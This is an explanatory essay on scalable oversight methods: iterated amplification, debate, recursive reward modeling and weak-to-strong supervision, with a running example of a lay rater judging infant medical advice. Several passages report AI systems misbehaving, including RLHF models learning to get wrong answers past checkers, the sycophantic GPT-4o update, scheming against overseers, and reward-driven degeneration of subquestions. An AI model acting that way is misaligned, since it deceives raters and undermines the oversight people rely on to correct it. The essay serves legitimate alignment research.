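# How iterated amplification, debate and sandwiching relate to weak-to-strong supervision

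## Supervising a system that knows more than its overseer

Scalable oversight aims to keep the supervision of AI systems reliable when the systems are more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the goal as supervision that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. To train an AI system, developers let it attempt a task many times, have an overseer (a person or a model) mark the attempts, and adjust the system towards those with good marks. If the overseer cannot tell good attempts from bad ones, it gives some of them the wrong marks, and the system learns from those marks too.

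Since 2018, researchers have worked on supervising systems that know more than their overseers, mainly through iterated amplification, debate, sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalization. Medical advice can illustrate all four. Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that a three-month-old has a cough but no fever and is feeding well, and asks when to worry. A rater with no medical training must then judge whether the chatbot's reply is good, and the developer will train the chatbot on that judgment. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses a similar example, with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 giving the health advice.

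### Training signals and human feedback

A training signal is information used to measure how well a system is doing in training, such as a label, a reward or a demonstration to copy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. In the game of Go, a program can count the score, so the signal is algorithmic. For driving well or classifying images, a person has to demonstrate the task or judge the result. For tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, one person can neither do the job nor understand it well enough to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for the outcome would eventually provide a signal, but learning from it would be very slow.

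The usual way to turn human judgement into a signal for a chat assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People look at the model's answers and rate them, or pick the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
3. The assistant produces a great many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

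*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines separate reward functions for three quantities: whether the answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimises only the reward model's score, and the developer hopes that correctness and approval rise with it. They probably will if a paediatrician rates the replies about the baby's cough. If the rater is untrained, approval starts to diverge from correctness, and so does the reward model's score.

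### When the rater cannot tell

RLHF works as well as it does because judging is often easier than doing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person who may be unable to steer a robot through a backflip but can recognise one on sight. The paper then discusses answers with flaws too subtle for the person to detect. Demonstrations and ratings both fail in such cases, as they do for our rater, who could not have written the correct reply about the cough and cannot pick it out either.

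*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how well lay people judge medical answers. GPT-3 answered questions from an online health platform, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. Then 96 members of the public saw a mixture of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers, without being told the source. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

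Suppose a developer used those verdicts as the reward, with one point for "valid" and none otherwise. Accurate answers would average 0.95 and low-accuracy ones 0.87, so medical accuracy would add 0.08 to the reward. Any change in style that raised approval of the low-accuracy answers by ten percentage points would give them a higher average reward than the accurate ones.

A small comparison of models newer than GPT-3 points the same way. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three commercial chatbots to 30 patient questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians scored them as more accurate and complete, so rewarding answers for being easy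 to follow would slightly favor less accurate ones. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the study had only fifteen raters and the two groups used different scales.

Lay raters can still catch some errors, though. In *But it sounded confident*, participants often, though not always, recognised inaccurate chatbot advice, and accuracy affected their trust more than the chatbot's tone did. The rater's verdict on the cough is therefore better thought of as noisy than as uninformative.

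A model can still learn well from noisy ratings if the errors are random. When a rater occasionally clicks the wrong button, the slips have no pattern, and a model trained on thousands of ratings averages them away. But if a rater always marks down advice to wait, believing that a good doctor prescribes something, the model will learn that bias. Irving and colleagues make the general point that a model trained on people's answers can improve on those answers only by removing unsystematic errors. A weak supervisor's errors are mostly systematic. Burns and colleagues note that they depend on the particular case, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

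Optimisation makes this worse, because training favours whatever scores well. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mild case, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the primary reward signal. OpenAI caught the problem quickly, but flattery is fairly easy to notice. A plausible reply that gave the wrong threshold for taking a baby to hospital would be much harder to catch.

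More worryingly, Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at getting wrong answers past human checkers without making them better at the task. On questions about a long story, the share of wrong answers that checkers accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. This result is in doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and attributed much of the effect to major bugs. In the story task, for instance, the reward model scored answers without access to the story. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the incentive to mislead is real, but 24 points is not a reliable estimate of its effect.

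### Two responses

One response is to improve the overseer's judgement, as scalable oversight methods try to do. The rater might ask the chatbot which symptoms would change its advice, have a second copy of the model look for mistakes in the reply, or break the question into smaller ones and check those. The developer then trains on the improved verdict. According to Burns and colleagues, such methods typically rely on some structure in the problem, for example that it splits into simpler parts or that an answer is easier to check than to produce. It is not obvious how to help the overseer with a problem that has no such structure.

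The other response leaves the rater's verdicts as they are and relies on the strong model to learn the right thing from them. This is the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. The argument for it is that a large language model has already learned a great deal of medicine from pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, so the labels only have to indicate that, of the many things it could do, it should give correct advice.

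A model trained on the rater's labels could learn to give either the medically correct answer or the answer this rater would approve. Both fit the labels when the rater is right, but only the second also fits the rater's mistakes. Burns and colleagues say that naive training rewards imitating the supervisor, including its errors. Whether a model actually does so is an empirical question.

Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong with help from three other researchers, regards the two responses as different approaches to the same problem and wants people to combine them freely. In one suggested hybrid, a rater asks the model to criticise both of its candidate answers, picks one, and states how confident they are in the choice. The developer then trains the reward model only on the choices the raters were confident about. Ansh is less sure about relying on generalization when the model is scheming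 (deliberately working against its overseers), because it is unclear what evidence would then justify trusting the result.

In practice the two kinds of response are more alike than they look. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) points out that many methods of both kinds still need the weak supervisor to provide labels, preferences or a final judgement on a complete answer. It proposes asking the supervisor only for criticism that the stronger model can use. In the cough example, the rater would no longer have to decide whether the reply is right or wrong, and could just note that it never mentions the baby's breathing.

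### The central assumption

Bowman and colleagues expect any solution to involve "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models". Behind that phrase is an assumption that most of this research shares: a weak judge, given AI help, can get correct answers from a capable but flawed assistant and can tell when it has done so. (A judge is an overseer whose task is to decide which answer or claim is correct.) The assumption bundles together three claims that can fail separately:

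- The assistant has the answer.
- The assistant's help makes the truth easier to pick out than a falsehood.
- The judge can tell when it has succeeded.

Cotra thought GPT-3 was "smart enough" to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user, so there was a gap between what it could do and what people could get it to do. Bowman and colleagues offer a testable definition of capability, under which a model is capable of a task if a small to moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest amount of good data, gets it to do the task well. But a model that has learned from medical research along with debunked research and forum posts might have no internal distinction between sound and unsound claims, in which case no amount of clever questioning would reveal one.

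For everyday medical questions, this worry has mostly gone away. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten written scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

**Help that favours the truth.** The same study shows that people can fail to reach the right answer even when their assistant has it. Bean and colleagues also recruited 1,298 members of the British public, and those who worked through the scenarios with one of the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse than a control group that used search engines or whatever else they would use at home. Some of the failures came from people leaving out symptoms, so that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations. The rest came after the models had made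 their suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those people finally wrote down, so people did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

These people were simply chatting, with no procedure designed to expose mistakes, and the models date from 2024. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that help automatically leads people towards the truth. An assistant that makes every answer more persuasive helps wrong answers as much as right ones. A scalable oversight method needs to favour right answers over wrong ones. Irving and colleagues claim that debate does this because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical matter.

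Researchers running an experiment can count how often a supervision method works because they have the correct answers, which they withhold from the overseer. A real overseer has no such answers to check against. Cotra asks how we can "even tell" whether the model is doing its best, and Bowman and colleagues want a technique to yield "justified confidence". Suppose a method gets the rater to the right verdict four times in five. If the rater knows which verdicts are doubtful, the developer can discard them and train on the rest. If not, the mistakes go into training with the same weight as the correct verdicts. People's sense of certainty is not a safe guide to which verdicts are right. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues were sometimes highly confident and wrong, and one of the people Bean and colleagues asked about their choice explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

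Later experiments test different claims in this list, so it is easy to take a result as evidence for the wrong one. Training a strong model on weak labels tests whether the model has the answer and whether those labels can bring it out, but it doesn't help the supervisor evaluate answers. Debates before a judge who lacks some of the information test whether argument favours the truth. Studies that record people's confidence along with their decisions provide some evidence about whether a judge can recognise it.

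*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical. That seems a little harsh, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three experimental papers from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time. The review's claim that validation at scale is limited is better supported.

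### From 2018 to 2023

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a model trains on answers that a person assembles from the model's own answers to subquestions. The same year Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two systems argue against each other and a person decides the winner. In 2021 Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to test such methods. It uses a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group trains the model with AI help, and researchers compare the result with what the experts can get. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran the first experiment on this plan, in which people questioned a chat assistant but did not train it. In 2023 Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained strong models on labels from weak models that had no assistance. Each study included only one of the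 two elements that Cotra's plan combined, AI help and training.

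## Iterated amplification: training on answers assembled from subquestions

Someone who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to put one together from smaller answers. The rater in the cough example could ask which symptoms are dangerous in a three-month-old, how fast a baby that age normally breathes and whether good feeding is reassuring, and then use the answers to write a reply. In iterated amplification, the model that the person is training answers these smaller questions.

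### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. H reads a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and asks a copy of X to answer it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes a final answer. H and the copies of X together are called Amplifyᴴ(X). X is then trained to predict the final answer from the original question alone.

Asking a person to do this for every training example would cost far too much, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. It should need much less data than X, because it only has to choose subquestions and combine the answers. Four processes run in parallel:

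1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains to predict H's decisions in those records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H has to keep contributing throughout training because X's subanswers change as X improves, and H′ has to learn how H would respond to the new ones.

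At the start X answers at random, so the team can do only what H can do alone. X learns to copy those simple answers, H uses X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. This works only while the team answers better than X does, because X learns by imitating the team. If the team did no better than X, X would learn nothing from it, and if the team did worse, X would deteriorate.

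DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learns in a similar loop. A search that uses the current network finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network trains to imitate the search. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, but Christiano and colleagues want to train models on questions that have no such score, so they use no outside reward. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how H splits the question and weighs the pieces. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, H has to decide how much a lower price matters relative to a disrupted neighbourhood. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn value judgements like this along with the ability to answer questions. But if H weighs the pieces badly, nothing outside the loop will correct the mistake.

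### A worked case

One of their test tasks involves permutations. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. Where does 1 end up after 13 applications of σ? H turns the 13th power into two 6th powers and one extra step:

- H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3.
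- H asks X for σ⁶(3), and X answers 5.
- H looks up σ(5), which is 8, and gives 8 as the final answer.

X then trains on the pair "σ¹³(1) = 8". Nobody splits the 6th powers any further at this point, so X must already know them. It learned σ⁶(1) = 3 from an earlier example, in which H asked for σ³(1), which is 2, and then σ³(2), which is 3. H can work out a 3rd power without X by looking up three single steps. X therefore learns the 2nd and 3rd powers first, then the 4th to 7th, then the 8th to 15th, and so on up to the 63rd. By the end, X answers directly, possibly by a method that doesn't involve halving.

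### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five tasks of this kind, raising the problem size from 8 to 64 elements as X improved. A hand-coded algorithm replaced the human H, and they counted how often the training process called it.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Two half powers, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
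| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | Look up x's definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the part of the graph containing x? | Find a vertex on the way to the label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
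| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0 add up to? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while X needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H. X still trained on an enormous number of examples, but H′ and X produced them, so the expert's workload was small. Producing them roughly doubled the computation per question. Each new example takes between three and ten calls to X and H′, and X then trains on it about ten times, so making an example takes about as much computation as learning from it.

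These results are good evidence that the loop can be stable without a reward. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or transit planning, partly because H immediately got the right answer whenever it asked where σ sends 5, whereas a rater who asks how fast a baby should breathe gets whatever answer X gives. The experiments also used a correct way to split every question that had been written in advance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether people could write one for interesting tasks in the real world.

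### Compounding errors

Small mistakes add up even when the question is split perfectly. If an answer depends on 32 independent steps and each is right 99% of the time, all 32 are right only about 72% of the time (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). The permutation task showed a mild version of this. The team needed several correct subanswers at once, so it was slightly less accurate on each band of powers than X was on the band below. X was also less accurate than the team it was imitating.

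Christiano and colleagues reply that the subanswers only need to help "at all". If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can learn from them, even if the arrangement is wasteful. In their shortest-path task, for example, H asks X for the first vertex on the route, then gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a neighbour at random. H checks that each candidate is next to the starting point and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. H can usually discard a bad suggestion, so it does little harm.

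This reply is convincing when H can compare candidates, but less so for long chains in which every step has to be correct. Suppose X can already answer a question directly with 80% accuracy, and H's method depends on the 32 steps above. The team would be right 72% of the time, and training X on its answers would make X worse.

Another remedy is to correct errors at each step before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With twenty disks, this takes over a million moves. Each call to a model produced a single move, and the system sampled moves until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the model picks the right move with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right move wins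 with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At 99% accuracy, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which would raise the 72% above to more than 99.99%.

By the same formula, voting backfires when the model is usually wrong. If it is right only 40% of the time, an answer with a three-vote lead has a 23% chance of being right, because the wrong answer is the more popular one. Voting works well against slips but entrenches mistakes the model makes consistently, and a weak supervisor's mistakes are mostly consistent ones. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the breakdown into steps themselves and left open how a system might find a good one.

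### Can people split up real tasks?

Early attempts with people were discouraging. In late 2018, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute shifts (*Solving math problems by relay*). Each volunteer saw only the notes and code that earlier volunteers had left. They solved four of the 40 puzzles they started. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. One puzzle passed through 41 people without anyone fixing a bug in a single line of code, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it.

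This result is only weak evidence against decomposition in general. The players were new to the format, a few of them did much of the work, and they worked one after another, whereas iterated amplification uses a tree of separate subquestions. According to one participant, some players spent their whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document, but when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, the next player could do it. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding subtasks that make sense on their own.

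The research organisation Ought (2020) tested the tree-shaped version. Someone who had read a film review made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another reader chose quotations against it. Judges who had not seen the review each assessed one step of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step did. On 49 claims, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations for and against it, and 69% when the argument also had a layer of subclaims. This improvement may not be reliable, because the researchers chose the scoring thresholds after seeing the data, and with other thresholds the 69% fell to 59% or 55%.

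Some of the errors came from splitting the task. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Only the full review made it clear that they were immature adults, so no short quotation could show this to a judge who saw only one step.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem on a much larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed algorithm cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, people supplied the training signal by writing summaries or choosing the better of two, and they looked only at the text the model had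 just condensed. Having them read the whole book for each judgement would have cost over fifty times as much.

The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular new books. Two people read each book in full and rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and just over 15% scored five, but its summaries on average were clearly worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any intermediate level, as one would expect if errors build up from one level to the next. Training on the upper levels brought no visible benefit, since a model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

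In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through small details, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary. Voting wouldn't help there, because the theme could be lost even if every summary were accurate.

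Wu and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification, with two important differences. They used a fixed algorithm to divide the books, and they did not train a single model to summarize a whole book directly. Their results give qualified support to the idea that people can supervise a large task through its parts, but they did not test whether a model can learn the whole process.

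### Splitting up the evaluation instead

A person might also divide up the work of judging the result and leave the task itself whole. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, called this recursive reward modeling. The user first trains an assistant with ordinary human feedback on a task that is easy to judge. That assistant then helps the user evaluate a more capable system, which can help evaluate the next. For example, to train a system to write fantasy novels, the user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of those jobs is easier than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues describe the method as iterated amplification in which the system learns from a learned reward instead of copying answers. It also resembles debate, where an opponent provides the assistance, and weak-to-strong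 research that trains a chain of increasingly strong students.

Leike and colleagues proposed this as a research direction and did not test it. They identified two ways it might fail. First, one assistant's mistakes could cause bigger mistakes in the next, and the paper leaves open whether training could reduce this effect. Second, the list of things to check might be incomplete. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, the novelist can write an unoriginal one and still be rewarded.

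Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested a single level of this. They trained a language model to write short summaries and to criticise them, then asked people to find flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight of the model's criticisms. People with help found about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had other people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% of the time without them, and the proportion of valid complaints hardly changed (71% and 73%).

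This is some of the better evidence that AI help can favour the truth, although people still missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the model could detect flawed summaries with how well it could explain the flaws, and concluded that it could probably detect problems that its criticisms left out. They found no clear sign that this gap closes in larger models. An assistant can therefore fail to pass on an answer it has, even when nobody has given it a reason to hide anything.

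If checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw, then checking a criticism of a criticism might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this first with people alone. On school mathematics questions, people were right 66% of the time when answering directly, 83% when comparing two other people's answers, and 91% when comparing two of those comparisons. Much of the rise came from extra labour, since a majority vote among five direct answers already reached 82%, but comparing comparisons was still nine points more accurate for the same effort.

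With AI answers, the upper levels added much less. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone and the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. People who compared two of the model's answers scored 69%, those who compared two of its criticisms scored 70%, and those one level further up scored 66%. Nearly all the benefit came from seeing the answers. The model's own accuracy also barely changed as it criticised its earlier output (63%, 62% and 64%), so people got little new information from the criticisms. At least with these models, adding more layers of criticism doesn't look like a promising way to supervise a system much more capable than the judge.

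### Decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Splitting up problems is now a common way to get more out of language models, but recent training methods that do this mostly rely on answers that someone can check. In *LADDER* (2025), for example, a model generates trees of simpler variants of a difficult integral and practises on them, and a numerical calculation checks every solution. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) is closer to the 2018 loop. Its models handle a long input by writing code that calls a model on parts of it. To teach a small model this skill, the researchers collected 2,250 runs from a much larger model, discarded those that scored zero or took only one turn, and trained the small model on the remaining 1,072. The 2018 loop had no benchmark score to filter out failures, and X had no larger model to learn from.

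*LADDER* and *Recursive Language Models* therefore do not test Christiano and colleagues' main hope, that a model can improve through decomposition when nobody can score the final answer. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) suggests one reason for caution. One model breaks a programming problem into subgoals, and another writes code for them. When the first model trained partly on known correct subgoals, it matched them 75 to 80% of the time. When it trained only on the reward from the second model's success, it matched them 2 to 9% of the time. The reward kept rising, but the system solved fewer than a fifth of the test problems. This was a single run in a narrow domain, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated X might eventually choose the subquestions itself. If it did so for reward, the subquestions could degenerate while the scores stayed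 high.

Decomposition is also used to check what AI agents have done. *FormalJudge* (2026) has a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules and break an agent's actions into small factual claims. A logic solver then proves whether the claims satisfy the rules. This rules out errors in combining the pieces, the step where the relay players and Ought's judges struggled. The language model can still get the rules or the claims wrong, in which case the proof is of little use.

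It is uncertain whether iterated amplification will work on tasks that are hard to reduce to formal rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling or debate would work when AI is used for safety research, where good work is hard to recognise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) avoids decomposition because some tasks do not split easily. It instead divides supervision by expertise and trains on labels that rule an answer out, which a specialist can often give without knowing the right answer.

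*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* addresses the compounding problem for a person who checks one model's answer over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often, in each round, a false claim passes the check and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The theory does not supply either rate, so anyone who wants the guarantees has to bound both for their own task. For the rater with the cough question, that would mean finding out how often an untrained person misreads a breathing rate or accepts a wrong one.

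## Debate: two systems argue before a weaker judge

Iterated amplification depends on a person asking the right subquestions. If the rater in the cough example never thinks to ask about the baby's breathing, no copy of the model will bring it up. Debate adds a second AI system with a reason to bring it up, because it wins by showing the rater what is wrong with the first system's reply.

### The game

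Irving and colleagues define the simplest version in five steps:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each system trains to maximise its own chance of winning. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

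The developer might instruct the judge to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. As in RLHF, a reward model replaces the human judge in most of the debates. After training, the developer can stop after step 2 and use the answer.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a system that opens with a false answer will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, so the best strategy is to open with the truth. Unlike a lawyer with a client to defend, each system chooses its own answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that training can get close to this equilibrium, and that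 the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out something the judge hadn't considered, that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It should not stop just because the judge feels sure, since this judge could have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

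A complete answer would also cover the beaches, the temperatures, the time of year and Hawaii. These considerations form a tree, in which each claim branches into possible objections and each objection into possible replies. The debate follows a single path through the tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because both sides choose their strongest move at every turn. If Bob had known a better objection to Alaska than suggesting Bali, he would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate individual moves in Go can watch two professionals play one game and get a fair idea of who is better.

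This requires some rules that people may find odd. A debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. A debater also wins by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas human debating competitions penalise anyone who leaves a point unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will not follow this second rule. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one.

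### From P to PSPACE

To see what debate could achieve with perfect players, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This gives an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory different problems need.

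If H answers questions on its own, it can handle the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This corresponds to training a model on people's own answers. If a system instead proposes a solution x and H only has to check it, H can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find, such as sudoku. The answer to a question q is then yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x makes H accept.

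An opponent adds a second quantifier. Alice chooses x, Bob responds with y, and Alice can win if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that H accepts some x whatever y Bob chooses. In the vacation debate, x is a destination, y is any alternative, and H only has to compare two places. Each further turn adds a quantifier and moves the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

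Theorists believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, but they have not proved even that P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-recognised "warmup".

Debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. By a textbook theorem, each such problem has an equivalent formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), with polynomially many variables and a polynomial-time H. Alice chooses the variables that follow an ∃, and Bob chooses those that follow a ∀. When both play optimally, Alice wins if the formula is true and Bob wins if it is false, so the answer can be read from who wins.

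Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, sketch why such a formula exists. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so if it reaches an answer at all, it does so within 2ᵐ steps. Suppose Alice claims the computer outputs "yes". She writes down the contents of its memory at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the computation is wrong. They repeat this with that half. After m rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. With m = 50, the full computation could take a quadrillion steps, but the debate takes 50 rounds.

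The mathematics behind debate is older than the proposal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a limited verifier to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving trick with prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, Bob says which half she has wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. Alice can choose where to hide the extra prime, but her two counts must add up to the total she has already given, so at least one of them must be wrong.

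| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 7 in 51–75, 4 in 76–100 | 51–75 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 51–63, 3 in 64–75 | 51–63 |
| 51–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 51–57, 2 in 58–63 | 51–57 |
| 51–57 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 51–54, 1 in 55–57 | 55–57 |
| 55–57 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 55–56, 1 in 57 | 57 |

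Alice now has to defend the claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 = 3 × 19, and Bob wins. The judge has done six small additions and tested one number. If Alice had said 25 and divided it correctly each time, Bob would have had no false claim to point to, and she would have won.

Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first billion numbers would take about 30 rounds. But Bob has to know the true count for every range that comes up. For numbers of up to n bits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which soon becomes impossible as n grows. Debate moves the hard computation from the judge to the debaters, and the theorem assumes that they can do it.

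### From perfect players to real ones

The judge can do even less work than in the primes example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Alice writes out every step of the check the judge would have made, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge inspects only that step. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input. This ignores a constant factor that depends on the length of the original check, but even a check with a trillion elementary steps would need only about 43 bits.

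The debaters are more of a problem, because in the 2018 theorem the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person needs to rule on only a fixed number of points. If a model drafted a contract, for instance, the person would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was. The debaters must, however, be able to write out reasoning that a careful person could in principle check from start to finish. These debates also cover fewer problems than the original theorem. For other problems, an honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step.

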